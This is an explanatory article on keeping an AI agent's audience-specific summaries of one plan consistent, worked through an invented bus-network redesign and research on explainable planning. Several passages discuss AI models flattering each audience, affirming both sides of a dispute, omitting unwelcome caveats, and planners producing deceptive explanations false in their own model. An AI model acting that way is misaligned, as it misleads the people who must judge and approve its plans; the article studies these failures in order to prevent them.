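# Keeping summaries of an AI agent's plan consistent across stakeholders

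## One plan described to several groups

An AI agent is software that pursues a goal by taking a series of actions on its own. Most current agents run on a large language model, a program that has learned to produce text from a very large amount of existing text. When an agent proposes a plan that affects several groups of people, each group usually judges it from a short summary of what the plan would mean for them. These summaries can differ for good reasons. But even when each one is true and welcome to its readers, the groups can form expectations that cannot all be met. Keeping the summaries consistent means writing and checking them so that all the groups judge the same plan, with the same expected results.

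### What a plan is and whom it affects

In the simplest case, an agent writes down its steps before acting. In *Plan-Then-Execute*, He, Demartini and Gadiraju (2025) tested these agents on everyday tasks, such as booking a flight or paying by credit card, where the person who asks for the plan is also the person it affects. The agent drafted a list of steps and sub-steps, which some users could edit, and then turned each step into calls to outside tools.

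A public plan is different because its stakeholders are the people it would affect and the people who have to approve it, whether or not any of them asked for it. *Large Language Model Assisted Transportation Planning through a Differentiable User Equilibrium Layer* (2026) describes an agent that takes a planner's request, such as relieving congestion on a limited budget, and works out from it an objective, the constraints, the available resources and the current state of the transport system. The agent then revises its proposals as a transport model returns results.

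The groups' interests conflict, as bus planning shows. Cho and Wu (2026), in *AGORA*, had a language-model agent propose and revise bus routes on two standard test networks, while other model-run agents played the residents at a public meeting. For the smaller network, with 15 nodes and 12 routes, one published design carried 98.9% of demand without a change of bus, at an operator cost of 312 (a proxy for the routes' running time). An algorithm that gave no weight to service quality reduced the operator cost to 66, but left about a sixth of demand either unserved or needing more than two changes. As Cho and Wu point out, no set of routes is best on every measure, so choosing one requires a value judgement.

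The people affected by that judgement get little help in making it. In 2022 the Massachusetts Bay Transportation Authority, which runs Boston's buses, held online hearings on a redesign of its network. According to Cho and Wu, people had a few minutes each to comment on the draft, most residents who spoke wanted to keep their own route, and the hearings gave them no structured way to weigh one aim against another.

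### Why people depend on summaries

A plan for a redrawn network contains routes, timetables, demand estimates and simulation runs, which few passengers or drivers have the time or training to work through. If an agent made the plan, its record of what it did can also run to hundreds of steps. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) describes users who receive an agent's intermediate outputs faster than they can properly review them. Researchers call the general problem scalable oversight, which *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) explains as supervising systems that do longer or more complicated work than people can fully check. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (2026) points out that people who delegate still have to find out whether the agent's choices serve their goals. They keep this responsibility even as they become less able to check the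 agent's work.

The evidence that summaries solve this problem is poor. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies, each with twelve people, of an agent that operates a web browser. In the first study, the agent displayed its plan, its actions and a summary of each group of actions. One task was to work out how much a family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium, and ten of the twelve completed attempts ended in a wrong answer. For the last study, the researchers built a display that also stated the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People found errors faster with it, but their overall accuracy hardly changed, and when they missed an error they felt more confident that the agent was right. The studies were small, so the sizes of these effects are rough estimates.

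He and colleagues found something similar in a study of 248 participants. Taking part in the planning and execution did not make people's trust match the results, and the researchers suspect that plausible-looking plans misled the participants.

The people in both studies could watch an agent work on a small task and inspect the outcome. A driver who reads a half-page summary of a new bus network has less to check it against. The consequences are still in the future, and the only other source for comparison is, perhaps, the summary sent to the finance committee.

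### The bus network

Suppose an agent working for a city's transport department proposes moving buses from little-used outer routes to a few busy corridors. The city and its figures are invented.

| What changes | Without the plan | With the plan, if ridership rises (probability 0.4) | With the plan, if ridership does not rise (probability 0.6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ridership | As now | Up by a tenth | No rise |
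| Driver posts | 600 | 600 | 540 |
| Bus budget | 40 million | 40 million | 36 million |
| Average wait, all riders | 10 minutes | 8 minutes | 8 minutes |
| Wait for the inner 80% of riders | 10 minutes | 6 minutes | 6 minutes |
| Wait for the outer 20% of riders | 10 minutes | 16 minutes | 16 minutes |
| Serious pedestrian injuries on the new corridors | 2 a year | 3 a year | 3 a year |

The waits and the injuries result from the new routes, so they stay the same whether ridership rises or falls. The average wait of 8 minutes is four-fifths of 6 minutes plus one-fifth of 16 minutes. The 4 million saved is the pay of the sixty drivers whose jobs the plan cuts, so the city cannot keep those jobs and still save the money.

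A real city may be able to cut costs without losing riders. *Applications of deep reinforcement learning to urban transit network design* (2025) reports a computed network for Laval, Quebec, with 17% less total route time than the existing one. It estimates that this network would save about 17% of operating costs and possibly attract more riders, though the estimate assumes, among other things, that buses run at the same interval on every route.

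Each row of the table records a *plan consequence*, which is a change the agent expects the plan to cause for some group, compared with leaving the network alone. The whole table, including the probabilities, is a small *shared consequence model*, the single recorded forecast that every summary is based on. A *tailored summary* is an account of the consequences for one audience, and a *claim* is one statement in it that a reader could check on its own.

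Now let the agent write one favourable sentence for each of four groups.

| Audience | Favourable sentence | What the sentence leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Drivers | If ridership grows, no driver's post will go. | A 0.6 chance that 60 of the 600 posts go |
| Finance committee | If ridership does not grow, the city saves 4 million of its 40 million bus budget. | A 0.4 chance that the city saves nothing |
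| Riders | The average wait falls from 10 minutes to 8. | One rider in five will wait 16 minutes |
| Corridor residents | Four riders in five will wait 6 minutes for a bus instead of 10. | Serious pedestrian injuries on the corridors rise from 2 a year to 3 |

Every sentence in the table is true, but the good outcomes described to the drivers and the committee cannot both happen. Either the drivers keep all their posts and the committee gets nothing, or the committee gets its 4 million and sixty posts disappear. The problem with the other two sentences is missing information, not chance. The average hides the longer waits that riders on the outer routes are certain to face. The corridor residents are told about waiting times but not about the injuries on their own streets.

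### Three tests for a set of summaries

The word "consistent" is too vague to explain what went wrong here, because the four sentences pass some reasonable tests of consistency and fail others.

A set of summaries is *compatible* when at least one forecast would make all their claims true. The drivers' sentence and the committee's sentence are compatible because a forecast can contain more than one possible future, and the forecast in the table makes both "if" sentences true. Without the "if", "No driver's post will go" and "the city will save 4 million" cannot both be true under any forecast, because the money is the drivers' pay. Each claim is possible by itself, so neither reader could discover the conflict alone. Somebody has to compare the two claims, and with more summaries and more numbers, this requires calculation.

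Language models are prone to a similar fault, which researchers call sycophancy, the tendency to side with whoever is talking to them. *Beyond Sycophancy* (2026) cites earlier findings that models will affirm both sides of a moral conflict depending on who is asking. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) measures this as the share of 1,591 paired accounts of a dispute on which a model tells both parties that they are not at fault. The parallel is loose, because a quarrel may have no guilty party, whereas sixty posts either go or stay. Still, an agent that writes for the drivers in one session and for the committee in another is in much the same position as a model that hears each side of a quarrel separately.

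Summaries can be compatible and still misreport the forecast. Suppose the agent tells all four groups that ridership will certainly rise by a tenth, that every post is safe and that the city will save nothing. These claims are consistent with each other, but the forecast gives that outcome a probability of only 0.4. A summary is *derived* when every claim in it is true in the shared consequence model. If all the summaries are derived, they are also compatible, because the shared model is itself a forecast that makes every claim true. The summaries in the example are compatible but not derived. Derived summaries can still be wrong if the forecast is wrong. If the agent has misjudged the chance of growth, they will all reflect the same mistake.

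The four favourable sentences are all derived, and therefore compatible, but they would still leave a driver badly informed because they are incomplete. A summary is *complete for its audience* when it contains every consequence that is material to its readers, including the bad ones. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) lists omission as a form of sycophancy, in which a model leaves out relevant concerns or caveats because raising them would be uncomfortable. A summary can also be complete without being derived. For example, a notice to drivers could set out the risk to their posts in full and then add a false claim about waiting times.

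Automated planning uses the same word differently. *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (2024) calls an explanation of a plan complete when it changes the user's picture of the problem enough that the plan appears to be the best one available. A driver could accept that the new network is the best available and still not know that sixty posts may be lost. Monotonicity, a related requirement in the same work, is closer to what drivers need. It means that no further information about the agent's model would make the plan look unworkable or worse than its alternatives. For a summary, the corresponding question is whether anything left out would change the reader's verdict. Answering this requires finding out what the readers care about, so completeness, unlike the other two tests, needs information from outside the forecast.

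For posts and money, at least, it is easy to write a pair of sentences that passes all three tests. The drivers would read, "There is a 60% chance that ridership will not grow, and then 60 of the 600 driver posts will go; if it does grow, all the posts stay." The committee would read, "There is a 60% chance of saving 4 million by cutting 60 driver posts, and a 40% chance of saving nothing." These are duller than the originals and about twice as long. A driver who saw the committee's sentence would learn how much cutting the posts would save and find nothing that contradicted the notice to drivers.

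### Different reasons and different facts

The groups do not need to read the same text. A summary can use "headway" for planners and "waiting" for passengers. The committee may want the budget line by line, but that much detail would make it hard for a driver to find the one figure they are looking for. The order can also differ, with posts first for drivers and injuries first for people who live on the corridors. These changes still require some care, because framing experiments show that a change of wording alone can shift people's judgements.

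Groups can also have different reasons for caring about the same fact. The drivers care about the sixty posts because they are livelihoods, and the committee cares because 4 million is at stake. A rider may support the redesign for the shorter wait while a committee member supports it for the possible saving, and neither has to accept the other's reason. Much ordinary political agreement works this way, and a summary can honestly open with whatever its readers care about most. It becomes dishonest when the facts change along with the reasons, so that one group hears the posts are safe while another counts on the money from cutting them.

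One way to tell whether two summaries differ in their facts or only in their reasons is to imagine the groups swapping them. If only the reasons differ, a driver who reads the committee's summary should find it oddly arranged and perhaps a little cold. If the driver learns from it that sixty posts may be cut, the agent gave the two groups different facts, even though every sentence it wrote was true.

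Zhu, Lu and Ding (2026) make a similar distinction in *Understanding-First AI Engineering*. They argue that how much a person needs to understand depends on who they are and why they need it, but that their preferences don't change what is true. One design they propose gives engineers, decision-makers and the public separate views of the same evidence. In their worked case, a community compares local energy schemes by output, land use and reliability. If the public view omits an uncertainty that remains in the technical account, that counts as a fault, and a named person must correct or withdraw the view.

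Adapting a summary to its audience can easily change a fact by accident. *Who Are You Explaining To?* (Musicco, Lombardi and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that explains a computer's prediction of diabetes or stroke risk to clinicians, patients and data scientists. One fixed record of the evidence limits what the texts can contain, and a separate plan for each audience governs how they present it. The patients' version deliberately leaves out the raw measurements. In one patient's draft, the drafting model simplified the layout by putting all the main factors behind a stroke prediction under a heading about why the result was positive, although two of them, hypertension and gender, had pushed the result the other way. A second model caught the error when it checked the draft against the record.

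A single shared forecast gives a great deal of power to whoever writes it. Zhu and colleagues concede that a shared account can become the authorised interpretation, and they allow for independent accounts where a matter needs adversarial scrutiny. If the drivers' union puts the chance of growth at 0.2 and the agent puts it at 0.4, they have a real disagreement, which belongs in the shared record where the committee can see it too. Changing the figure only in the drivers' copy would make the summaries inconsistent again.

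### Where the evidence comes from

The steps are finding out what each group needs to know, writing the shared consequence model, choosing the wording, drafting the summaries, checking them, and deciding who may read each one. A brief search found no test of the whole sequence on an agent's plan. Zhu and colleagues make the closest proposal, but their cases are hypothetical and they write that the effectiveness of their approach remains to be tested.

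Most of the existing evidence comes from neighbouring fields and concerns single steps. Raza, Radwan and colleagues (2026) observe that most research on explaining AI systems still deals with static or single-step outputs, whereas an agent's risks depend on a whole course of action. Research on automated planning does cover whole plans. Its main approach, which *Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems* (2026) reviews, explains a plan by correcting the user's mistaken picture of the problem. Some versions produce one explanation to suit several possible users. This is a step towards serving several audiences, but these explanations aim to show people why the plan makes sense, not how it will affect them.

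The system of Musicco and colleagues comes closest to a test of generating several texts from one record. Language-model judges preferred its versions for clinicians and patients to those of every rival system, while simpler prompts did better for data scientists. In the small human evaluation, fifteen people, five from each audience, each rated six texts written for their own group. None of them compared versions written for different groups, as a suspicious driver might compare the committee's copy with their own.

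## Finding out what each group needs to know

Whether a summary is complete depends on what its readers care about. Researchers in explainable AI, who try to make AI systems' behaviour understandable to people, have asked users what they want to know. Researchers in automated planning have worked out, partly with mathematics, what a listener has to learn before a plan makes sense. Neither group was studying decisions like a bus driver's vote, so their results need some adapting.

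### Explanations for a particular audience

By 2018 most researchers agreed that AI systems should be explainable, but they disagreed on what "explainable" meant. In *Stakeholders in Explainable AI*, Preece et al. (2018) attributed the disagreement to several distinct communities, whose concerns were broadly compatible but not identical and who therefore wanted different things from an explanation. Later definitions mention the audience explicitly. Bello, Bello and colleagues (2025), in *Explainability in Context*, quote one from earlier work that begins "Given an audience" and counts an AI system as explainable if it produces details or reasons that make its functioning clear or easy to understand. Under this definition, a text that explains a system to its developer may not explain it to a patient.

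*What Do We Want From Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)?* (2021) argues that an explanation meets people's needs through the understanding it gives them. On that view, a correct explanation achieves very little if its reader can't follow it. Practice has lagged behind the theory. Partnership on AI, a non-profit that brings together companies, researchers and civil society groups, held a workshop on a problem it saw: explanations were serving engineers but not affected groups or decision-makers.

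Several researchers have listed what each group needs to know. Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues (2023) review a number of these lists in *Explainable AI*. Hind and colleagues proposed in 2019 that people affected by a decision need to know whether it treated them fairly, regulators need to know that decisions are fair and safe, and developers need to know whether the system works as expected. IBM built a similar demonstration that shows different screens to a bank customer, a loan officer and a data scientist. These lists are sensible, but Hoffman and colleagues call many of them speculative because few of the researchers had asked the people concerned what they needed to know.

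### What eighteen practitioners asked for

Hoffman's team asked stakeholders what they needed to know and first reported the results in 2021. *The Stakeholder Playbook for Explaining AI Systems* (Hoffman, Klein and colleagues, 2021) is meant to help developers allow for the different ways in which people need to "look inside" a system. It lists what people in various roles want explained, whom they need to be able to reach, and what an explainer should be careful about.

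The researchers interviewed 18 professionals, 16 men and two women, whom they found through their own contacts. All had postgraduate degrees and experience with AI or autonomous systems, and they included former military staff, government and private-sector scientists, and consultants. The interviews averaged 23 minutes and followed seven set questions, including how someone had explained the AI system to them, what they needed to know about it to carry out their responsibilities properly, and whether they could recall cases where knowing more would have helped. The team then sorted the answers by theme and by the role each person was speaking from.

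Roles mattered more than groups. Almost everyone had held more than one role (the 2023 paper gives "all but two" in one place and "every one" in another), so a developer's remark might come from earlier experience as an end-user. People in different roles also sometimes wanted the same thing explained in the same way. Legal and contracting professionals, for example, may need similar explanations and may both find computer science difficult. Roles will overlap in the bus city too. A driver who lives on an outer route and takes the bus to the depot stands to lose both a job and six minutes of sleep, but a summary for drivers would cover only the job.

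The researchers had expected all 18 interviewees to want explanations, and better ones than they were getting, but only about half said they always did. Some were indifferent, one saw no need to understand the algorithm in detail, and only three said explicitly that they wanted to know how the AI works. The exact share depends on the question. In the 2021 abstract, the figure covers people who always needed better explanations, and in the 2023 discussion it covers people who were interested in receiving any. Half is only about nine people, so the figure is weak evidence of how common the attitude is elsewhere.

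Many of those who did want to know more asked for things that explanation software seldom provides. They wanted to know how a system fails and misleads, as well as how it works. They asked about the data that went into it more often than about its inner workings. Several preferred to change an input and see what happened, or to sit with an engineer they trusted and ask, in one man's words, "a lot of dumb questions". Some needed to understand a system well enough to explain it to someone else, such as a commander. A union representative who has to answer members' questions about the bus plan is in the same position, and needs to know more about it than the members do.

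The main weakness of this evidence for an agent's plan is that all the interviewees worked with AI. The researchers also asked them how the systems worked, but not how a system's decision would affect their own lives. A driver may have no interest in how the agent searched for routes but still badly need to know about the sixty posts. The finding that half the interviewees did not always want explanations is therefore a good reason for a summary to omit how the agent works, but not the consequences of its plan.

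### The Information Commissioner's six types

The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), addresses consequences more directly in *What goes into an explanation?*, its guidance for organisations that use AI to make or support decisions about individuals. The guidance describes six types of explanation, which also work as a checklist for a plan.

| Type of explanation | What it covers | A question it raises about the bus plan |
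|---|---|---|
| Rationale | The reasons for the decision, in plain language | Why move buses from the outer routes to the corridors? |
| Responsibility | Who developed and manages the system, and who can review its decision | Who in the transport department can change the plan? |
| Data | What data the decision used, and how | Which passenger counts did the agent use? |
| Fairness | Steps against bias, and whether the person got equitable treatment | Why do outer riders wait longer when everyone else waits less? |
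| Safety and performance | How accurate, reliable, secure and robust the system is | How good were the agent's earlier ridership forecasts? |
| Impact | Effects on the person and on wider society | What will happen to my post, my wait or my street? |

ICO divides each type of explanation into a process version, about how the organisation built and governs its system, and an outcome version, about the particular decision. The difference matters most for impact explanations. "We carefully considered the effects on staff" is a process explanation, and a driver can't learn from it how the plan would affect them. The outcome version might describe what each possible result would mean for the driver. ICO says people should be able to understand the negative, neutral and positive consequences, and that an impact explanation often suits the time before a decision, when they can still choose whether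 to take part. It also says impact explanations are mainly about showing forethought, but for a plan that readers have to approve or resist, I would focus mainly on outcomes.

The checklist helps a writer avoid leaving out a whole type of information. It doesn't help choose which facts to include within a type, and the ICO accepts that a reader may not need all six types. Someone still has to decide which consequences each reader needs to know.

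### Explaining a plan by correcting the listener

Research on automated planning offers an exact account of what a listener needs to hear. In *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*, Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2017) observe that older planning systems explained a plan in terms of their own model of the task, on the assumption that the listener had the same model. A *model* here consists of the starting situation, the goal, and the available actions, with what each action requires, changes and costs. A plan that is optimal in the agent's model, meaning that no other plan reaches the goal at lower cost, can look wasteful or even impossible in the listener's.

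An explanation, on this account, is a set of changes to the listener's model. Every change has to agree with the agent's model. Write L for the listener's model, E for the changes, L + E for the corrected model, and C(π, L + E) for the cost of the agent's plan π in that corrected model. The explanation is *complete* when

C(π, L + E) = the lowest cost of any plan in L + E.

In other words, once the listener has taken in the explanation, they can't think of a better plan. The researchers acknowledge that this assumes the listener can work out the best plan for themselves.

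Their example is a robot called Fetch, which has to carry a block from one place to another. Fetch may topple over if it moves with its arm out and its torso raised. The listener doesn't know three things:

- Moving requires a tucked arm.
- Moving requires a lowered torso.
- Tucking the arm also lowers the torso.

The robot's plan is to pick up the block, tuck its arm, move, and put the block down. Tucking the arm looks like a wasted step to the listener. The robot only needs to explain that moving requires a tucked arm. The listener can then find no shorter plan and accepts the robot's. Chakraborti and colleagues call the shortest explanation that works *minimally complete*.

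Now suppose the listener learns from the manual that moving also requires a lowered torso. Nobody has told them that tucking the arm lowers the torso, so the plan seems to be missing a step. They had accepted the plan, but now they conclude that the robot can't carry it out, even though everything they have heard is true.

A *monotonic* explanation rules this out because it stays complete whatever else the listener learns from the agent's model. For every further set of true changes F, the plan must still have the lowest cost in L + E + F. For Fetch, it is enough to say that moving requires a lowered torso and that tucking the arm lowers the torso. If the listener later learns that the arm must also be tucked, the plan still has the lowest cost because it already includes the tucking.

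The guarantee holds only if the agent's model is correct. If the model is wrong about the torso, or about the chance that ridership will grow, outside information can still change the listener's mind.

### The price of an explanation that lasts

Monotonic explanations are usually a little longer than minimally complete ones. Chakraborti and colleagues tested both on standard planning problems, creating the listeners' models by randomly deleting parts of the agent's model. In four block-stacking problems where the two models differed in ten places, the minimally complete explanations needed two or three changes and the monotonic ones needed three to five. In four problems about planetary rovers, the two kinds were the same length. Monotonic explanations also took longer to compute. For the block-stacking problems, they took between five and eighteen minutes, compared with about two minutes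 or less for the minimally complete ones.

People seem to give the fragile kind of explanation when they try to be brief. *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* describes a study whose participants had to explain a plan to a teammate with a different map. When the researchers asked them to keep the information to a minimum, most of the explanations were minimally complete. I suspect that a press officer who trims a notice to half a page does the same thing without meaning to mislead anybody.

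Leaving things out can be reasonable. Chakraborti and colleagues point out that doctors tell patients less than they tell other doctors, and that schools teach Newton's physics before Einstein's. But a patient who must consent to an operation has a stronger claim than a physics pupil to hear whatever would change her mind, because she has a decision to make, and the driver is more like the patient.

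The favourable sentences about the bus plan have the same weakness as the first explanation of Fetch. A rider on an outer route may support the plan because of the average wait, then stop supporting it when she learns how long her own wait would be.

The comparison fails in one respect, because the outer rider has goals of her own. In model reconciliation, the goal is part of the agent's model, and an explanation succeeds if the plan looks best for that goal. This is always possible, because a listener who learns everything ends up with the agent's model, where the plan is optimal by definition. The outer rider could accept every figure in the forecast, understand the plan, and still oppose it. As in model reconciliation, a summary should leave the reader with a stable verdict, but that verdict need not be favourable. If an outer rider reads that her wait will rise to 16 minutes and decides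 to object, and nothing else in the forecast would change her mind, the summary has succeeded. The same test applies when someone checks the finished text.

### Several listeners at once

The agent rarely knows exactly what a listener believes, and a notice to drivers has 600 readers who may believe different things. *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* handles both problems by marking each uncertain belief as one the listener may or may not hold, so k uncertain beliefs give 2^k possible listener models.

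In its example, a robot is searching a damaged building while a human commander directs it from outside. The robot is unsure about four of the commander's beliefs: two about which paths are open, one about whether the robot can use its hands, and one about whether clearing rubble requires hands. This gives sixteen possible models of the commander. The robot could work out the shortest explanation for each model separately, but those explanations might be inconsistent with one another. The bus summaries have the same problem. A *conformant* explanation is a single set of changes that makes the plan optimal in every possible model. In the example, three changes are enough for all sixteen.

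The robot can check two models instead of sixteen cases. In one model, every uncertain point makes the task as easy as possible, and in the other, every point makes it as hard as possible. If the plan is optimal in the easy model and can still be carried out in the hard one, it is optimal in all the models between them. Any better plan that worked in one of those would also work in the easy model, where the robot's plan is already optimal.

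The book also defines the *robustness* of an explanation as the total probability of the listener models in which it works. A conformant explanation has a robustness of 1. An agent could accept 0.95 to keep the text shorter, but the 5% for whom the explanation fails may all be drivers on the same shift.

Giving everybody the same text tells many people what they already know. According to the book, this can annoy them and reduce their trust, so the agent should first ask what they know. For example, if the commander already knows that a certain path has collapsed, the robot doesn't need to explain anything more. An agent could ask drivers in conversation but not through a printed notice, and six hundred conversations would produce six hundred different accounts for somebody to compare.

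### Explanations that are false in the agent's own model

So far, every change to the listener's model has had to agree with the agent's own model. Chakraborti and colleagues note at the end of their paper that a planner without this restriction could generate explanations that are false in its own model, and so deceive people. They mention white lies, acknowledge significant ethical concerns, and call the subject a rich set of research problems. *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* later gave a chapter to obfuscation and deceptive communication, with sections on when an agent should lie and how it can. Its preface, however, says it is not clear whether we want AI agents to tell even white lies, and that designers should aim for systems that don't exploit people's mental models to harm them.

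The search for a short explanation can favor false claims even if nobody intends to deceive. The planner looks for the smallest set of changes that makes its plan look best. Allowing false changes gives it more sets to choose from, so the shortest explanation can become shorter but not longer. Telling the drivers that "ridership will certainly rise" takes four words, and it would reassure them more than any true statement about their jobs could. A city that scored its agent only on brevity and on how many readers accepted the plan would reward such sentences. Requiring every summary to be derived, with each claim true in the shared consequence model, rules out these false changes.

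### Choosing the required items

A *required item* is a consequence that a given audience's summary may not leave out. The work described so far suggests a way to choose these items, though nobody appears to have tested it as a whole:

1. List the groups, by role.
2. Write down the decision that each group faces.
3. Go through the forecast row by row and mark every consequence that could change that decision, alone or together with others.
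4. Make those consequences the group's required items, each with its size, its probability and the people it falls on.

Listing roles means that a driver who lives on an outer route gets the items required for both of her roles. Starting from decisions is consistent with what Hoffman and colleagues report from a 2020 workshop, where participants from industry, universities, law and policy wanted explanations to match the actions that recipients might take.

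The city should ask the groups themselves about the second and third steps. In the playbook interviews, people spoke more often about other people's need for explanations than about their own, and four of them said that another group did not need its own kind of explanation. It is better to ask a few drivers, before they see the plan, what would make them vote against it, even though a depot manager will probably have firm views on what drivers need to know.

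The drivers have to decide how to vote on the plan in their union, and each of them also has to decide whether to start looking for other work. The 60% chance that 60 of the 600 posts will go could change either decision. So could whose posts they are, which isn't in the forecast. If the city chose the 60 at random, each driver's chance of losing a post would be 0.6 × 60/600, or 6%. If it dismissed the 60 newest drivers, the chance would be 60% for them and zero for everyone else.

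The budget matters for the vote, because a union that wants to save the posts will ask whether the city could find 4 million elsewhere. In this example it can't, because the saving is the drivers' pay. *Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems* extends model reconciliation to cases like this, where no plan can do what the listener wants. The method looks for a smallest set of constraints that cannot all hold together. Here the constraints are that all 600 posts stay, that the city saves 4 million, and that the money can come only from drivers' pay. Removing any one of them resolves the conflict, so the union can see which constraints it could challenge. Serious injuries on the corridors also belong on the drivers' list, because the drivers will be at the wheel.

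To decide whether to object to the plan and whether to keep using the bus, outer riders need to know that their wait will rise from 10 minutes to 16 whether or not ridership grows. Those deciding whether to object may also want to know what others gain, which is the comparison a fairness explanation calls for. Learning that the wait for the inner 80% will fall from 10 minutes to 6 will persuade some outer riders that the sacrifice is worth it and make others angrier. Their summary should include this figure because either reaction could change their decision. The average of 8 minutes is optional because it adds nothing new to the other two figures.

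| Group | Decision | Required items |
|---|---|---|
| Drivers | How to vote on the plan | A 60% chance that 60 of the 600 posts go; the 4 million saved is those drivers' pay; serious pedestrian injuries on the new corridors rise from 2 a year to 3 |
| Drivers | Whether to look for other work | The same 60% chance; which posts would go, and when (missing from the forecast) |
| Outer riders | Whether to object | Their wait rises from 10 minutes to 16 whatever happens to ridership; the inner riders' wait falls from 10 minutes to 6 |
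| Outer riders | Whether to keep using the bus | Their wait rises from 10 minutes to 16; the date when the new timetable starts (missing from the forecast) |

The third step needs a limit, because if every fact that could sway any reader became a required item, each summary would grow into the whole forecast. Some outer riders, for example, would oppose any plan that might put sixty drivers out of work, and a few might care about the corridor injuries. ICO's guidance doesn't specify how likely or how large a consequence must be before people have to hear about it, so the city will have to set its own threshold, such as one reader in ten saying the fact would change their decision, and write it down where the groups can dispute it. Facts below the threshold can go in an appendix.

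The table doesn't show whose posts would be cut or when the changes would start. An agent that filled these two gaps while drafting would be inventing facts for one audience, so both questions have to go back to whoever maintains the forecast.

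## Writing one shared consequence model

Before the agent drafts anything, the transport department still has to decide whose posts the bus plan would cut and when the changes would start, and record both answers where every summary will draw on them. For example, the new timetable might start on 1 September, and the department might then count riders for a year. If ridership had not grown by the end of that year, the 60 most recently hired drivers would lose their posts at the start of the second.

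Given these answers, the 60 newest drivers should now expect to bear the whole risk, and the finance committee should expect that it can't save anything in the first year, whatever happens to ridership.

### What the record has to contain

A bare entry such as "60 posts may go" leaves too much for the drafter to fill in. Each row of the shared consequence model therefore has the same fields. For the bus plan, with sources as invented as the figures, it might look like this:

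| Consequence | Group affected | Without the plan | With the plan | Probability | Time span | Source | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ridership grows | All riders | As now | Up by a tenth | 0.4 | By the end of year one | Ten redesigns in similar cities, four of which gained riders | Low |
| Driver posts go | The 60 most recently hired of 600 drivers | 600 posts | 540 posts | 0.6 | From the start of year two | The department's staffing decision | High, once ridership is known |
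| The city saves money | Finance committee and taxpayers | 40 million a year | 36 million a year | 0.6 | Every year from year two | Payroll | High, once ridership is known |
| Waits get shorter | Inner 80% of riders | 10 minutes | 6 minutes | 1 | From 1 September | New timetable | High |
| Waits get longer | Outer 20% of riders | 10 minutes | 16 minutes | 1 | From 1 September | New timetable | High |
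| More serious injuries | Pedestrians on the new corridors | 2 a year on average | 3 a year on average | Same whether or not ridership grows | From 1 September | Injury rates on streets with similar bus traffic | Low |

Below the rows, the record lists the outcomes that exclude each other:

- Ridership grows, or it does not.
- All 600 posts stay, or the city saves 4 million a year.

This list helps prevent a misreading of the rows, which give a 0.4 chance that every post stays and a 0.6 chance that the city saves money. Someone who took these for independent events would multiply them and get a 0.24 chance of both. The real chance is zero, because both depend on ridership and the money saved is the drivers' pay.

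Probability is the forecaster's estimate of how likely an outcome is, and confidence describes how good the evidence for that estimate is. The 0.4 has low confidence because it comes from ten cities, which could easily have produced two successes or six if the underlying rate were 0.4. The staffing row has high confidence once ridership is known, because the department controls how many drivers it employs but not how many people take the bus.

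The baseline is what would happen without the plan, which may differ from what is happening now. In this example the two are the same. But if retirements were going to reduce the posts to 580 anyway, the plan would cause only 40 of the 60 losses, and a notice attributing all 60 to it would be wrong.

The average wait of 8 minutes has no row because anyone can calculate it from the two waits that have rows. If the agent stored the average separately, somebody could correct one figure and forget to update the other.

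The record also has to define its terms. *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal* (2026), which covers ways of explaining what an AI model does internally, warns that some terms mean different things in different professions. To an engineer, a "matrix" may be a table of data, while a biologist may think of the surroundings of a cell. Similarly, a bus planner might calculate the "wait" as half the interval between buses, while a rider means the time she spends standing at the stop. The committee will want to know whether the "saving" is before or after redundancy payments. If the record defines each term once, the summaries can use whatever words suit their readers and still refer to the same quantity.

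### Fixing a version before drafting

Suppose the agent writes the drivers' notice on Monday and gives a 60% chance of cuts. On Wednesday two more cities report that their redesigns gained riders, bringing the total to six out of twelve, so the agent raises the probability of growth to 50%. On Thursday it writes the committee's summary and gives a 50% chance of savings. Each text matches the record on the day it was written, but a driver who compares them will find two different probabilities for the same event.

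The remedy is to freeze one version of the record, draft every summary from it, and print the version number on each summary. New evidence then goes into version 2, and the city either redrafts all the summaries or tells readers that the existing ones are out of date. Each version needs a date, the name of the person who approved it, and a list of what changed and why. The city also has to keep the old versions, because somebody may later ask what the drivers knew when they voted.

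The agent can find the claims affected by a change more easily if it notes which rows each claim relies on. If the outer wait rises from 16 minutes to 18 in a new version, a search for that row finds the outer riders' notice and any sentence about the average, which rises from 8 minutes to 8.4.

Finalizing the record before drafting also keeps the agent from changing its forecast to suit the summary. Suppose the agent wants to write "cuts are unlikely", but the recorded probability of cuts is too high to support that wording. If the record is still open, lowering the probability is easier than changing the sentence and produces a more welcome summary. After a person has approved the record, the agent can only change the sentence.

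### The closest existing proposals

In *Towards Personalized Explanations for Health Simulations*, Giabbanelli and Agrawal (2025) propose a procedure that also establishes the facts before adapting the text. A health simulation can follow many artificial people over time to estimate, for instance, how a healthy-eating campaign would affect hypertension. Policymakers, clinicians and patients could all use the results, but few of them want to search through tables of output.

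First, a language model turns the simulation's structure and results into four trial summaries, one for each combination of two content options and two style options. At least two modellers read each summary and mark its factual errors as false information, faulty reasoning or irrelevant material. If the summaries are unsatisfactory, the team has to find out whether the fault arose in describing the model, describing the results or summarising them, and then repeat the check. Stakeholders see the summaries and react to them only after this step. The language model then writes new versions to suit each group, which must "logically follow" from the content the modellers approved.

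Nobody has yet tested the whole procedure. Giabbanelli and Agrawal tested a questionnaire that measures readers' empathy on seven people, who took a median of about 19 minutes, and they suggest a randomised trial of whether tailored summaries change people's decisions. Their fixed reference also differs from a consequence model, because the modellers approve pieces of text instead of a table of outcomes. If the approved texts are consistent with each other, two summaries that follow from them can't contradict each other. But either could still leave out something its readers need, and the procedure has no step for comparing the patients' version with the policymakers'.

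Giabbanelli and Agrawal also point out that generated text is hard to trace to its source. The text can vary with the language model's settings and even with the order in which the program feeds in the parts of the simulation. A city that wants to reconstruct how a sentence reached its drivers should therefore record those settings next to the version number.

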